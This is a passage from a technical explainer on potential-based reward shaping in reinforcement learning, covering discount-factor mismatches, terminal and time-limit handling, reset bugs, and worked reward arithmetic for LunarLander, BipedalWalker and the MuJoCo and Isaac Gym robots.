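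If the designer leaves the factor out, g is 1 and the multiplier is 1 for any γ below 1. A wrong factor can be much worse. With g = 0.95 and γ = 0.99, the multiplier is −4. Climbing from Φ = 0 to Φ = 1 and staying there then gives a total of −4, while never climbing gives 0, so the reward meant to encourage progress penalizes it. A designer who tries several values of γ in the learner has to change the factor in the reward each time.

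Some set-ups have more than one discount factor. *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?* (Wu, Wang and Yao, 2026), which studies language-model agents, discounts the rewards for individual steps by a factor β but leaves the final outcome undiscounted. A shaping term in the sum of step rewards cancels only if it uses β.

Frame skipping causes a similar mismatch. Many environments repeat each action for several simulation frames and return the summed reward. This doesn't affect the plain difference, because the differences for four frames add up to the potential after the fourth frame minus the potential before the first. But if the code applies exact shaping with a factor of 0.99 on every frame, while the learner discounts by 0.99 once per decision, an agent that holds Φ = 1 loses 0.04 per decision instead of 0.01. Over an endless task, its discounted losses total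 4, whereas it would lose only 1 by dropping to Φ = 0 on the first frame and staying there. Computing the shaping reward once per decision, from the states before and after all four frames, with the learner's γ, avoids this.

The right γ also depends on how much time passes between decisions. Tan and colleagues write it as γ = e^(−λh), where h is the length of a step and λ is the discount rate per unit of time. If a designer makes each decision last four times as long and wants the agent to look equally far ahead in seconds, a γ of 0.99 becomes 0.99⁴, or about 0.961, and the factor in the reward has to change with it. With shorter steps, omitting the factor leaves a smaller leftover on each step, but there are more steps, so the total is still about λΦ per unit of time.

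## The last step, the time limit and the reset

The agent never leaves the last state of an episode, so no later step takes back what it received for arriving there. Designers handle this last reward in one of three ways. With γ = 1, these are the totals, with the corridor agent that walks from cell 0 to the goal in cell 9 as an example:

| Rule for the last step | Last reward | Episode total | Corridor |
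|---|---|---|---|
| Zero potential at the end | −Φ(s_T−1) | −Φ(s₀) | 0 |
| Ordinary difference | Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_T−1) | Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) | 9 |
| Fixed payment R | R | Φ(s_T−1) − Φ(s₀) + R | 8 + R |

Exact shaping sets the potential after the last step to zero. Using the ordinary difference there instead leaves the final potential in the total, which some designers want as partial credit for unfinished work. In simulated robotics, it is common to replace the last reward with a fixed value. In the Isaac Gym version of Ant that Rofunc reproduces, a fall replaces the whole last reward with a constant called `death_cost`, and the moon-landing exercise also overwrites its last reward. An Ant that throws itself forward as it falls gets no progress reward for the last step, but it keeps the rewards for progress in earlier steps.

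### Why the potential has to end at zero

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows with a small example how the ordinary rule can change the best policy. An agent in a state with Φ = 0 can step to either of two goals, and both end the episode. The first goal gives a task reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000. The second gives 100 and has a potential of 10. If the goals' potentials are not set to zero but the shaping is otherwise exact, the agent gets 1,000γ at the first goal and 100 + 10γ at the second. It then prefers the first goal whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

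This happens because the discounted total includes the term γᵀΦ(s_T), which the agent can influence by changing where and when the episode ends. If Φ is zero at both goals, the shaping reward for either step is 0, and only the task reward determines which step is better.

In earlier work, Grześ had proposed setting the last shaping reward to zero instead of the last potential. He now points out that this only moves the problem back one step. Suppose each goal has an antechamber with the potential that the goal had before. Without discounting, the agent receives 1,000 for entering the first antechamber and nothing for the goal. On the other route it receives 10 for the antechamber and 100 for the goal, so it still chooses the wrong goal. A fixed last shaping reward has the same weakness, because Φ(s_T−1) stays in the total.

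The same error can mislead several agents at once. Grześ describes a two-agent game with end states worth +10, −10 and +9. Giving the −10 state a large potential makes that state a stable outcome, in which neither agent gains by changing its behaviour alone.

A final potential of zero is sufficient, but other values can also work. Grześ shows that without discounting, any constant works if it is the same at every goal. With discounting, a constant C leaves γᵀC in the total, where T is the number of steps the agent takes to finish. If C is 9 and γ is 0.99, the corridor agent keeps 8.22 for finishing in 9 steps and 5.45 for finishing in 50. A positive constant therefore rewards finishing sooner, and a negative one rewards finishing later. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) give a more general condition in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*. At every step, the expected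 final potential, discounted back to that step, minus the current potential must not depend on the action the agent chooses at that step. Their method of giving a bonus and taking it back before the episode ends relies on this more general condition.

### A negative potential rewards every ending

Under the zero rule, a step into a terminal state gives a shaping reward of −Φ(s), where s is the state the agent leaves. If Φ is the negative of a distance, this reward is positive, and the agent gets it for dying as well as for reaching the goal.

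Khabibullaev and Dandekar work this out for their grid with lava. The potential is the negative of the straight-line distance to the goal divided by the starting distance, which is about 8.5 cells, so it is −1 at the start. Halfway to the goal it is −0.5. With γ = 0.99, the two rewards there are:

```
step into lava:              0.99 × 0  +  0.5               =  0.50
best step towards the goal:  0.99 × (−3.24 / 8.49)  +  0.5  =  0.12
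```

Stepping into the lava gives four times as much shaping reward as the best ordinary step, but it brings no advantage when the whole episode is counted. From the halfway point, the discounted shaping rewards add up to 0.5 on every route that ends in a terminal state. The agent receives this amount all at once if it steps into the lava, or gradually if it walks to the goal. The two routes differ in task reward, which is 0 for the lava and 0.94 for reaching the goal in 20 steps.

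An untrained agent has not yet learned to expect the later rewards, so stepping into the lava can look like the better move. Khabibullaev and Dandekar therefore predicted more deaths early in training, and their experiments confirmed this.

A designer might lower the potential of the cells next to lava to keep the agent away from it. Khabibullaev and Dandekar subtract 0.118 from the potential of these cells in one variant. The agent then gets less for entering such a cell, but it also gets 0.118 more for stepping from that cell into the lava. Stepping into the lava and reaching the goal from the same cell both give −Φ(s), so no potential can penalize the fatal step more, and a penalty for dying has to come from the task reward.

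### A positive potential makes the goal look bad

If Φ is positive, the last step cancels the agent's earlier gains from shaping. With the cell number as the potential and a task reward of 1 at the goal, the step from cell 8 into the goal gives 1 − 8 = −7. Waiting in cell 8 gives only −0.08 per step at γ = 0.99. Waiting forever gives a discounted total of −8, so finishing is still better by the task reward of 1. But when the agent first reaches the goal, it receives by far its lowest reward so far.

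Müller and Kudenko derive a limit on the potential that avoids this. If the agent's value estimates start at zero, Φ has to stay below the goal reward in every state one step from the goal. Dividing the cell number by 10 meets this condition. The last step from cell 8 then gives 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, while a crash from there gives −0.8. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* applies the limit by capping a learned potential at 0.9 when the goal reward is 1.

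Scaling does not help if the task gives −1 for every step, including the last. Reaching the goal and crashing from the same state then give the same reward, so any potential that makes one attractive also makes the other attractive.

Shifting a negative potential upwards can also reduce the reward for reaching the goal. When Khabibullaev and Dandekar add 1 to a potential based on the shortest path, the shaping reward for the step into the goal becomes −(1 − 1/B), where B is the length of the path from the start. For a path of 12 cells, that is −0.92. An agent that finishes in 20 steps gets a task reward of 0.94, so its total reward for the last step is only about 0.03.

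### Terminal states and time-limit cuts

Many episodes end because they reach a step limit, not because the agent has reached a goal or crashed. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) treats such an ending differently depending on whether the limit is part of the task.

If the time limit is part of the task, as in a game that lasts five minutes, running out of time is a terminal state. The agent should then observe how much time remains, since the best action may depend on it. Pardo and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot to hop as far as possible in 300 time steps. When the remaining time was included in its input, the robot learned to throw itself forward just before the end.

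If the time limit exists only to give the learner varied starting points, the agent would have gone on earning rewards had the episode not been cut short. Most learners can account for these unobserved rewards by bootstrapping, which means using their own estimate of the state's value instead. The target for a value estimate is normally the reward plus γ times the estimated value of the next state. If the next state is terminal, the target is the reward alone, but if the time limit ended the episode, the learner should still add the discounted estimate.

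If a robot gains 1 unit of progress per step and could run forever, its state has a value of 100 at γ = 0.99. If the learner treats the time limit as a true ending, the target for the last step is 1 instead of 100, even though the robot was running as well as before.

Pardo and colleagues compared ways of handling the time limit on a small grid with goals worth 50 and 20, a penalty of 1 per move and episodes of three steps. An agent that treated the limit as terminal but could not see the time always headed for the nearest goal, even when it was too far away to reach in time. An agent that could see the time stayed put when it could not reach a goal in time. An agent that bootstrapped at the limit learned to go for the most rewarding goal, which is the best policy without a limit. Bootstrapping also let the hopping robot train on episodes of 200 steps and then hop for at least a million steps.

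Older environment code made this hard to get right because it returned a single signal, `done`, for both kinds of ending. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* explains why the organisation behind the Gymnasium library replaced it with two signals, `terminated` and `truncated`. In July 2022, only one of the top four Google results for a tutorial on a popular learning algorithm handled the difference correctly. Farama Foundation's *Gym Migration Guide* gives the corrected line:

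```
target = reward + (1 - terminated) * gamma * next_value
```

An episode can be cut off for reasons other than a time limit. Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* gives the example of a robot that leaves the permitted area, if that boundary is not part of the task.

### What potential to use at a cut

Grześ requires the potential to be zero in the state where an episode ends, even if a time limit ended it. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue past it. Müller and Kudenko follow this rule. Khabibullaev and Dandekar instead keep the usual potential at the time limit, which suits different learners than Grześ's rule does.

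Let V(s) be the value of a state without shaping, so that its value with exact shaping is V(s) − Φ(s). If the learner bootstraps at the cut and keeps the ordinary potential, its target is:

```
task reward + γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_T−1) + γ(V(s_T) − Φ(s_T))
    =  task reward + γV(s_T) − Φ(s_T−1)
```

This is the unshaped target minus Φ(s_T−1), as it should be. The learner's value estimate for the final state already subtracts Φ(s_T), so the reward must keep its Φ(s_T) term to cancel this. If the code set Φ(s_T) to zero in the reward and the learner still bootstrapped, the target for an agent cut off in cell 8 would be too low by 0.99 × 8 = 7.92.

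A learner that treats the cut as the end of the episode has no such estimate to remove the potential. If the code keeps Φ at the cut, an agent in cell 8 after 50 steps has 4.84 left over in its discounted total. Later cuts leave less, and at Khabibullaev and Dandekar's limit of 324 steps the final potential has a weight of only 0.04. The safe rule is to set Φ to zero exactly where the learner stops bootstrapping.

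### A previous value from the last episode

If the stored potential is not updated at a reset, the first difference of the new episode includes the jump to the new starting position, which the agent did not make. Suppose the corridor agent has just reached the goal, and the code puts it back in cell 0 without updating `previous`. The first step of the new episode gives 1 − 9 = −8, and the other eight steps give 8 in total. An agent that reaches the goal every time therefore scores 0 per episode, the same as one that never leaves the start.

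The agent's first action does not affect the size of the jump, so the best action does not change. But the rewards at the start of an episode depend on how the previous episode ended, and the learner has no information that explains why they vary.

Ant's reset function prevents this. It puts the robot back at its starting position, computes the distance to the target, and writes the resulting potential into both `prev_potentials` and `potentials`. Updating `prev_potentials` alone would not be enough, because before each reward the code copies `potentials` into `prev_potentials` and then computes a new `potentials`. The subtraction would then use the old value from the previous episode. The potential is the negative distance divided by the time step, so if the time step is 1/60 of a second and the robot has run 50 units, the error would be −3,000, which cancels all the progress reward of the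 previous episode.

Stored experience can become outdated in a similar way when the potential is learned. The vision-model method that caps its potential at 0.9 recomputes the shaping rewards of all stored steps each time it retrains the potential.

### A goal that moves during the episode

A jump can also happen without a reset. Pardo and colleagues built a task in which a ball pushes a cube to a target, and the target moves to a new random place when the cube touches it. The agent gets a reward of 1 per target and no shaping reward. Suppose a designer adds a reward equal to the decrease in distance between the cube and the target. The last push closes a gap of 0.1, and the target then moves to a place 3 units from the cube. If the code measures the distance after the target moves, the step that completed the task gives a reward of 1 + 0.1 − 3 = −1.9.

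To avoid this, the code can compute the reward with the old target and then overwrite the stored value with the potential for the new one. Each target then brings a reward of 1 plus the full distance the cube had to travel. That is reasonable if progress is the whole task, but the differences no longer cancel across targets, so an agent that can move the goal without reaching it can exploit the reward. For example, if a switch moved the corridor's goal from one end to the other, an agent could step towards the goal, press the switch, step back towards the new goal and press it again, earning 2 per round trip.

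If the jumps are left in, the same loop totals zero, because the two presses of the switch together subtract 2 from the reward. When the difference is a hint added to a task reward, the designer should leave the jumps in, since exact shaping remains valid when the potential changes over time. The large negative reward at each target may slow learning, but the agent regains that amount on the way to the next target.

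## LunarLander's reward, term by term

LunarLander is a moon-landing task whose code stores the previous step's potential in `prev_shaping`. Oleg Klimov wrote it for OpenAI's Gym, a library of practice tasks, and Gym's successor, Gymnasium, still includes it. Its reward combines the change in progress since the previous step, a penalty for using fuel, and a fixed amount at the end of the episode.

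A craft starts at the top centre of the screen with a random push and has to land between two flags on uneven ground. The simulation runs at 50 frames per second. In each frame the agent can do nothing, fire the main engine, or fire one of two side engines that turn the craft. According to Gymnasium's current *Lunar Lander* documentation, an episode terminates when the craft crashes, drifts off the side of the screen or comes to rest, and a time limit cuts it off after 1,000 steps. An episode counts as solved if it scores at least 200 points.

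*Summarising and Comparing Agent Dynamics with Contrastive Spatiotemporal Abstraction* (2022) says that an undocumented force analysis in the physics engine distinguishes a landing from a crash. The code uses a simpler rule: the craft has crashed if its body touches the ground, but its legs may touch it.

### Distance, speed, tilt and legs

In simplified form, the reward code in *lunar_lander.py* is:

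```
potential = -100 * distance - 100 * speed - 100 * abs(tilt)
            + 10 * left_leg_down + 10 * right_leg_down

reward    = potential - previous
previous  = potential
reward    = reward - 0.30 * main_power - 0.03 * side_power

if body_touched_ground or abs(x) >= 1:   reward = -100
if at_rest:                              reward = +100
```

plangym, a library with a faster copy of the exercise, uses the same formula, and so does gmgn, which reproduces the current version in the programming language Rust. The one difference is that gmgn skips the test for rest after a crash, while the Python code could in principle overwrite −100 with +100. This should hardly ever matter, because the episode ends in the frame in which the body touches the ground, when the craft is still moving.

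The code measures distance from the pad in half-screens, so one unit is 10 metres sideways but only 6.67 metres vertically. It scales the two speeds differently again. Each of these changes lowers the potential by 10 points:

| Quantity | Change worth 10 points |
|---|---|
| Sideways distance | 1 m further away |
| Height | 0.67 m higher |
| Sideways speed | 0.5 m/s faster |
| Vertical speed | 0.75 m/s faster |
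| Tilt | 0.1 radians (5.7 degrees) more |
| Legs | one leg leaves the ground |

The code combines the horizontal and vertical components with Pythagoras' theorem, so the figures for distance and speed apply only when the craft is displaced or moving along only one axis. Every quantity in the potential is also in the agent's observation, so Φ is a function of the state, as the 1999 theorem requires.

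The craft starts 1.41 units above the pad, which gives a potential of −141 before speed is counted. The random push gives the craft a speed of up to about 4 m/s in each direction, which lowers the starting potential to about −193 on average and about −240 at the lowest. The reset function runs one frame with the engines off to store this first value. plangym also saves the stored potential whenever it saves a position, because a program that jumps back to an earlier position would otherwise receive a reward for the jump.

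### What one frame is worth

A craft falling at v metres per second gains 0.3v points per frame for getting closer. Gravity adds 0.2 m/s to its speed each frame, which subtracts 2.7 points. The sum is negative until the craft reaches 8.9 m/s, so a craft falling freely from rest receives negative rewards for almost a second, although it is heading straight for the pad.

Firing the main engine for one frame changes the vertical speed by about 0.35 m/s. If the craft is falling, the speed term gives the agent 4.7 points more than it would get with the engine off, and the fuel penalty is 0.3 points. The speed term therefore affects a single decision far more than the fuel term does. However, the agent loses those 4.7 points if it speeds up again, while the fuel penalty is permanent.

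Gravity adds 0.2 m/s of downward speed per frame, and firing the engine removes 0.35, so an upright craft that starts and ends at rest must fire in 57% of frames, regardless of which ones. The fuel penalty therefore works like a time penalty of 0.17 points for each frame in the air. According to a comment in the code, the built-in autopilot loses about 30 points to fuel per landing, which corresponds to 3.5 seconds of flight. The fastest possible descent, free fall followed by braking at full power, takes 2.1 seconds and loses 18 points.

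### Six episodes in points

Without discounting, the differences add up to the potential just before the last step minus the potential at the start. The table assumes that the craft starts without a push, at a potential of −141. In the two powered crashes it is falling at 3 m/s, and in the hovering case it stays 2 metres above the pad.

| Episode | Change in Φ | Fuel | Last step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
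| Lands on the pad | +161 | −30 | +100 | 231 |
| Lands 0.8 units from the pad | +81 | −30 | +100 | 151 |
| Crashes on the pad | +101 | −30 | −100 | −29 |
| Hovers until the time limit | +111 | −172 | none | −61 |
| Crashes 0.8 units from the pad | +21 | −30 | −100 | −109 |
| Never fires an engine | −42 | 0 | −100 | −142 |

The craft that lands on the pad ends with a potential of +20, because it is upright and motionless with both legs on the ground. The craft that never fires its engines gains 141 points for getting closer to the pad but loses 183 for hitting the ground at 13.7 m/s.

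A push at the start raises all of these totals because it lowers the starting potential, and the agent gets those points back when it slows the craft down. With an average push, a clean landing scores about 283 instead of 231. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (Simmons, De Ath and Everson, 2026) reports a best average close to this, 280, in a slightly modified LunarLander where one agent controls the main engine and another the side engines. The push does not change the best policy, but it can make the scores of two equally good landings differ by almost 100 points.

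### Ten points per leg, once

According to the documentation, the reward for each step increases by 10 points for each leg touching the ground. Read literally, that is a level reward. A craft standing on both legs would collect 20 points per frame, so five frames of standing would earn as much as finishing. An agent would then have a strong incentive to avoid coming fully to rest, if it could.

In the code, leg contact is part of the potential. The agent gets 10 points when a leg touches down and loses them if the leg lifts off again, so bouncing or rocking from leg to leg earns nothing overall before discounting. A comment in the code gives this as the intention. With γ = 0.99, a leg that touches down for ten frames and lifts off again still earns the agent about 1 point, because the later loss is discounted more.

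Version 1 of the environment added the leg term to the reward and leg contact to the agent's observation. Without the observation change, the potential would have depended on something the agent could not observe directly. Version 2 began to count the energy spent. The changes listed for version 3 affect wind, reproducibility and the limits of the observations, but not the reward formula.

### The potential that stays in the total

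LunarLander leaves the last potential in the total, unlike exact shaping, which removes it. In the table, the last potential adds 20 points to the total for the landing on the pad and subtracts 183 from the total for the free fall. This 203-point difference is about as large as the gap between the +100 for landing and the −100 for crashing.

This departure gives the agent its incentive to aim for the pad, since the +100 is the same wherever the craft comes to rest. If the code subtracted the final potential at the end of the episode, a landing on the pad and one 0.8 units away would both score 211, and flying to the pad would only waste fuel.

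*From Sparse to Dense* (2025) notes that LunarLander rewards landing anywhere on the surface, and adds a distance-based reward near the ground. It treats the default reward as its sparse baseline, although that reward already contains a distance potential. Simmons and colleagues also observe that the reward permits landing anywhere, while human players aim between the flags. They subtract 25 points for landing just outside the flags, rising to 100 at the edge of the screen, which cancels the whole landing bonus. The potential already subtracts 20 points at the flags and 100 at the edge, so their penalty roughly doubles the existing incentive.

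Without their penalty, it may be reasonable for an agent to land safely away from the pad. Suppose it can land 0.8 units away and be sure of scoring 151 points, or try for the pad and score 231 if it succeeds and −29 if it crashes. Trying for the pad gives a higher expected score only if the chance of success is above 69%.

### The difference that the last step discards

The fixed final reward replaces the last difference in potential instead of being added to it. This has no practical effect on a gentle landing, because a craft at rest has almost the same potential as it had one frame earlier.

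When the craft crashes, the code replaces the last difference with −100 instead of adding −100 to it, which keeps the penalty for impact speed in the score. The ground stops the craft almost at once, because the code gives it no bounce, and a sudden stop raises the potential. If the code added −100 to the last difference, the freely falling craft would regain most of the 183 points it lost for speed. Its total would be about +41 instead of −142, and a hard impact would be penalized no more than a soft one.

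The documentation described this wrongly for years. An earlier version of the Gymnasium page calls the ±100 an "additional" reward, as does the description inside *lunar_lander.py*. The current page says the step's reward is "replaced (not added to)". Anyone who rebuilt the environment from the older description would have penalized crashes much less.

### What discounting changes

The code leaves out the discount factor γ, so each step's reward includes a leftover level reward of (1 − γ)Φ. For a motionless, upright craft one unit from the pad, Φ is −100, so at γ = 0.99 the leftover is −1 per frame. That is about six times the fuel penalty for hovering there, which is 0.17 per frame. Leaving out γ therefore discourages waiting far from the pad and favours getting close, slow and upright early, which the designer also wants.

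Putting γ back would make the undiscounted score misleading, as in Khabibullaev and Dandekar's grids. The same hovering craft would receive about +0.83 per frame after the fuel penalty, or 830 points over 1,000 frames, far above the 200 points that count as solving the task.

Discounting also shrinks the reward at the end. Simmons and colleagues equate 20,000 training steps with about 85 episodes, or about 235 steps per episode. At their γ of 0.99, a reward of 100 on the last of 235 steps is discounted to about 10 at the start. Early in the flight, the potential differences therefore determine most of the discounted reward the agent can gain or lose.

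Near the ground, discounting can discourage the agent from flying to the pad. Each frame of delay before landing loses about 1 point of the +100, plus 0.17 for fuel. Flying sideways towards the pad at 1 m/s gains 0.2 points per frame, so a craft that is already low and off to one side would have to average almost 6 m/s to make the trip worthwhile. The autopilot in the code limits its tilt to 0.4 radians. At that tilt, covering 5 metres from standstill to standstill takes about 2.2 seconds, an average of 2.3 m/s. Under these assumptions, the agent does better to land where it is. With γ = 0.999, the break-even speed falls to about 1.4 m/s, and flying to the pad becomes worthwhile. An agent that corrects its course on the way down avoids the problem, since the sideways movement then adds little time.

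Simmons and colleagues say that the fuel penalty is there to discourage inefficient hovering. Without discounting, it is a strong deterrent, because another 900 frames in the air loses the agent 155 points, more than a crash does. With γ = 0.99, however, even endless hovering loses only about 17 points. For a craft hovering 2 metres above the pad, a crash half a second later loses about 85 points, and a successful landing gains about as much. On these rough figures, the agent should attempt the landing only if it succeeds at least 40% of the time. An unskilled agent therefore has a reason to stay in the air, although this arithmetic isn't evidence that agents learn to do so.

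### What agents learned from it

*SALSA-RL* (2025) had to change the reward to train an agent to hover. It removed the rewards for leg contact and landing, moved the target 0.2 units above the surface, and imposed a penalty of 300 for touching the ground, crashing or leaving the screen. It also added 0.2 points per step for staying in the air, slightly more than the 0.17 fuel penalty for hovering, so a steady hover earns a small net reward.

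Under the default reward, the result depends heavily on the learning algorithm. In *Teaching Agents the "Principle", Not the "Reward"*, Yang (2026) trained three standard algorithms on it, with ten runs each. PPO agents brought the craft to rest in 98.8% of episodes and took a median of 520,000 steps to reach 90%. DQN agents did so in 57.2% of episodes, with large differences between runs, and agents trained with a discrete-action version of SAC never landed. An agent's failure to learn LunarLander is therefore weak evidence that the reward is at fault.

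Yang also tested another reward for change, which measures how much each action moves the craft's velocities towards reference values that depend on its position and motion. PPO trained on this signal landed in 0.1% of episodes. Yang's own method uses the same kind of signal but judges each action only by its immediate effect, without adding up later rewards, and it landed in practically every episode.

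Yang does not explain the gap, but the signal fails the closed-loop test. It rewards the drop in half the squared deviation, measured against the reference before the action, and that reference changes as the craft moves. Suppose the reference is +1 in one place and 0 in another, and the craft shuttles between them at speed 1. Turning round at the first place changes its velocity from −1 to +1 and gives a reward of 2. Turning round at the second changes it from +1 to −1 and gives 0. Each round trip therefore gives a total reward of 2, which an agent that maximises a long-term sum can collect repeatedly, but an agent that looks only one step ahead cannot plan for.

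Finding good weights is difficult even when the terms are given. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 people who use reinforcement learning in their research or work to tune LunarLander's eight reward weights to match an expert's preferences between pairs of recorded flights. Six of them saw a score for how well their weights agreed with the expert, and the other five did not. The participants changed their weights between 40 and 50 times on average. Agents trained on the resulting rewards touched down on the pad in 63% of episodes for the group with the score and 20% for the group without it. The groups were small, and the results varied widely within each.

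## Forward motion in BipedalWalker, MuJoCo and Isaac Gym

LunarLander gives 100 points for a landing, so progress is only part of what it rewards. In BipedalWalker, also by Klimov, a two-legged robot has to cross slightly uneven ground and gets no bonus for arriving. Apart from a small penalty for effort and a penalty for falling, all its points come from the change in a potential. The running robots in Isaac Gym and the physics engine MuJoCo also have to move forward, but most of them get an additional reward just for staying upright.

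### BipedalWalker: 84 metres for 364 points

The Rust library gmgn reproduces this environment as well. Its reward code, simplified, is:

```
potential = 130 * x / 30 - 5 * abs(tilt)
reward    = potential - previous
previous  = potential
reward    = reward - 0.028 * (torque_1 + torque_2 + torque_3 + torque_4)

if body_touched_ground or x < 0:   reward = -100
```

Here x is the forward position in metres, the tilt is in radians, and each torque runs from 0 to 1. The robot starts at 4.67 metres, and the episode ends once it passes 88.67 metres. Every metre adds 4.33 points, so the 84 metres in between give 364. Gymnasium's *Bipedal Walker* correctly describes the 300-odd points as accumulating along the way. The code gives no single bonus for reaching the far end, although a comment in gmgn that lists 300 points for doing so makes it sound as if there is one.

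To solve the task, the robot needs 300 points within 1,600 frames, or 32 seconds, so it can lose at most 64 points to the torque penalty. Full torque in all four joints loses 0.112 points per frame. A robot that needs the entire 32 seconds can use 36% of full torque on average, while one that is twice as fast can use 71%. The torque penalty thus penalizes slow progress, as the fuel penalty does in LunarLander.

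Because the tilt is part of the potential, the robot loses points for leaning over but not for staying that way. It loses 1.5 points once when it leans forward by 0.3 radians (17 degrees) and regains them when it straightens up. If the penalty applied to the level of tilt instead, the robot would lose 1.5 points every frame it held that lean, or 2,400 over the whole time limit, which is far more than it can earn by completing the course.

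A fall replaces the last reward with −100. Without discounting, a robot that stands still until time runs out scores 0, and a robot that runs and then falls scores higher than that if it has covered more than 23 metres. At γ = 0.99 and the slowest pace that finishes in time, it needs only 9 metres, because the penalty comes after the rewards for progress and is discounted more.

The reset in gmgn is simpler than Ant's. It leaves the stored potential empty and gives no progress reward on the first frame. This prevents the previous episode's potential from causing a jump in reward, and the robot loses only the reward for one frame of movement.

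In Multiwalker, an environment similar to BipedalWalker in the multi-agent library PettingZoo, three two-legged robots carry a package together. The forward reward is the change in the package's position, so a robot earns no forward reward for running ahead without it.

### Dividing by the time step

Gymnasium's MuJoCo robots get a forward reward of (x after − x before)/dt, where dt is the time between two actions. This is the robot's average forward speed over the step, in metres per second. If HalfCheetah, a two-dimensional, two-legged runner, moves forward 0.1 metres in a step of 0.05 seconds, its forward reward is 2. An older Gymnasium page on Ant reverses the subtraction, which would reward backward motion, although the page also says that forward motion gives a positive reward.

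Since dt is constant, the sum still telescopes. Without discounting, the forward rewards of an episode add up to the net distance divided by dt. The current versions of the five robots differ widely in what a metre is worth:

| Robot | dt | 1,000 steps last | Forward reward per metre |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.05 s | 50 s | 20 |
| Ant | 0.05 s | 50 s | 20 |
| Humanoid | 0.015 s | 15 s | 83 |
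| Walker2d (two legs, flat) | 0.008 s | 8 s | 125 |
| Hopper (one leg) | 0.008 s | 8 s | 125 |

Humanoid's figure includes a weight of 1.25 on its forward reward. The other four robots each earn 1,000 points for moving at a steady 1 metre per second for 1,000 steps, although HalfCheetah covers 50 metres in those steps and Hopper covers 8. A score in these environments therefore measures speed, and converting it to distance requires dt.

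The designer sets dt through the frame skip, the number of physics steps per action. In its announcement of version 5, the Farama Foundation recommends a dt between 0.01 and 0.1 seconds for people who load their own robots, because shorter steps allow more precise movement but require more actions to cover a given distance. Hopper and Walker2d have a dt just below that range.

If a designer doubles HalfCheetah's frame skip from 5 to 10, each step lasts 0.1 seconds, and a robot running at 2 metres per second covers 0.2 metres per step instead of 0.1. The robot still gets 2 points per step because the code divides distance by the step's duration. Without this division, the forward reward per step would double while the other per-step rewards and penalties stayed the same, so the designer would have to tune the weights again. The division also brings the terms to a similar size. An Ant moving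 at 1 metre per second covers only 0.05 metres per step, so without the division its forward reward would be tiny compared with the bonus of 1 it gets for each step it stays up.

With one-off rewards, by contrast, dividing progress by dt makes their relative weight depend on the frame rate. Isaac Gym's Ant also divides by dt and receives a fixed `death_cost` when it falls. If dt is 1/60 of a second, 10 metres of progress give 600 points, but at 1/30 they give only 300, so the same `death_cost` counts twice as much relative to the distance covered. BipedalWalker doesn't divide by dt, so the full course gives 364 points at any frame rate and the −100 penalty for falling keeps its relative weight. Its total torque penalty, however, would double if the simulation ran at 100 frames per second instead of 50.

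Dividing by dt gives a speed only if dt is the time between two rewards. If a designer keeps the same frame skip but adds a wrapper that repeats each action four times and sums the rewards, the agent gets the sum of four average speeds, or four times the usual reward. The Isaac Gym code that Rofunc reproduces uses the length of a physics step as dt. If the robot acted only on every second physics step, each difference would cover two steps but the code would divide it by the length of one, so the reward would be twice the speed.

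### Isaac Gym's distant target

Isaac Gym's Ant bases its potential on the distance to a target 1,000 metres ahead instead of using the x-coordinate directly. The potential is the negative of that distance divided by the timestep, dt. With a dt of 1/60 of a second, the potential starts at −60,000 and rises by 1 per step when the robot approaches the target at 1 metre per second.

At that range, moving closer to the target is almost the same as moving forward. A robot that drifts 10 metres to the side at the start changes its distance by only 5 centimetres, so the progress term hardly penalizes drifting. Separate terms reward posture and direction. On every step the Ant gets 0.5 for being alive, a fixed amount if its body leans less than about 22 degrees, and another amount for facing the target. It gets the full facing reward within about 37 degrees of the right direction. Beyond that the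 reward shrinks, and it becomes a penalty when the robot faces away. These are all level rewards, since the robot collects them for as long as it holds the posture.

### A position that the agent cannot see

By default, the MuJoCo robots don't observe how far they have run. Gymnasium's *Half Cheetah* lists eight positions and nine velocities in the default observation, which leaves out the x-coordinate. The stated purpose of the omission is to encourage behaviour that doesn't depend on position. BipedalWalker's observation contains no coordinates either. Isaac Gym's Ant observes its body height and the angle to the target, but not the distance to the target.

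Older Gym documentation gives another reason for omitting the x-coordinate: the reward is computed from it, so hiding it forces the algorithm to work out an abstract idea of it from the rewards. But when the reward is a difference, the algorithm has little to work out, because the observation still includes the forward velocity, which together with the chosen action largely determines how far the robot will move in the next step.

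A level reward would be much harder to predict. A HalfCheetah running at 2 metres per second gets the same observations after 10 metres as after 90, but its reward would be 10 at the first point and 90 at the second. HalfCheetah's episodes always last 1,000 steps, so this offset would add noise to learning without changing the best way to run. For a robot whose episode ends when it falls, the offset would also change the best policy. Each further step would be worth 10 points at 10 metres and 90 points at 90 metres, so the robot should run more cautiously the further it has come, but it can't observe that distance.

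The same problem is a practical argument against exact shaping here. With γ = 0.99 and Isaac Gym's potential, the exact form would give an Ant 600 points per step for standing still at the start and 570 for standing still after running 50 metres. Moving at 1 metre per second would add only 1 point to either. Rewards for identical observations would therefore differ by 30 points because of a distance that the learner can't observe. The plain difference gives 0 for standing still in both places.

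### Early speed and final distance

Without discounting, the total forward reward depends only on the start and end positions. With discounting, it is the weighted average of the positions reached minus the starting position, all divided by dt. At γ = 0.99, the first 100 steps carry 63% of the weight. Those steps last 5 seconds in HalfCheetah and 0.8 seconds in Hopper.

Here are the forward rewards of three imaginary HalfCheetahs over a full episode:

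| Behaviour | Distance | γ = 1 | γ = 0.999 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s for 10 seconds, then stands still | 40 m | 800 | 725 | 346 |
| 2 m/s throughout | 100 m | 2,000 | 1,265 | 200 |
| Stands still for 40 seconds, then 4 m/s | 40 m | 800 | 326 | 0.1 |

At γ = 0.99, the cheetah that sprints and stops earns a much higher discounted return than the one that runs two and a half times as far. Most robots never have to trade distance for a fast start, because one that can sprint for ten seconds can usually keep going. The discount factor matters when the fastest start leaves the robot unable to continue.

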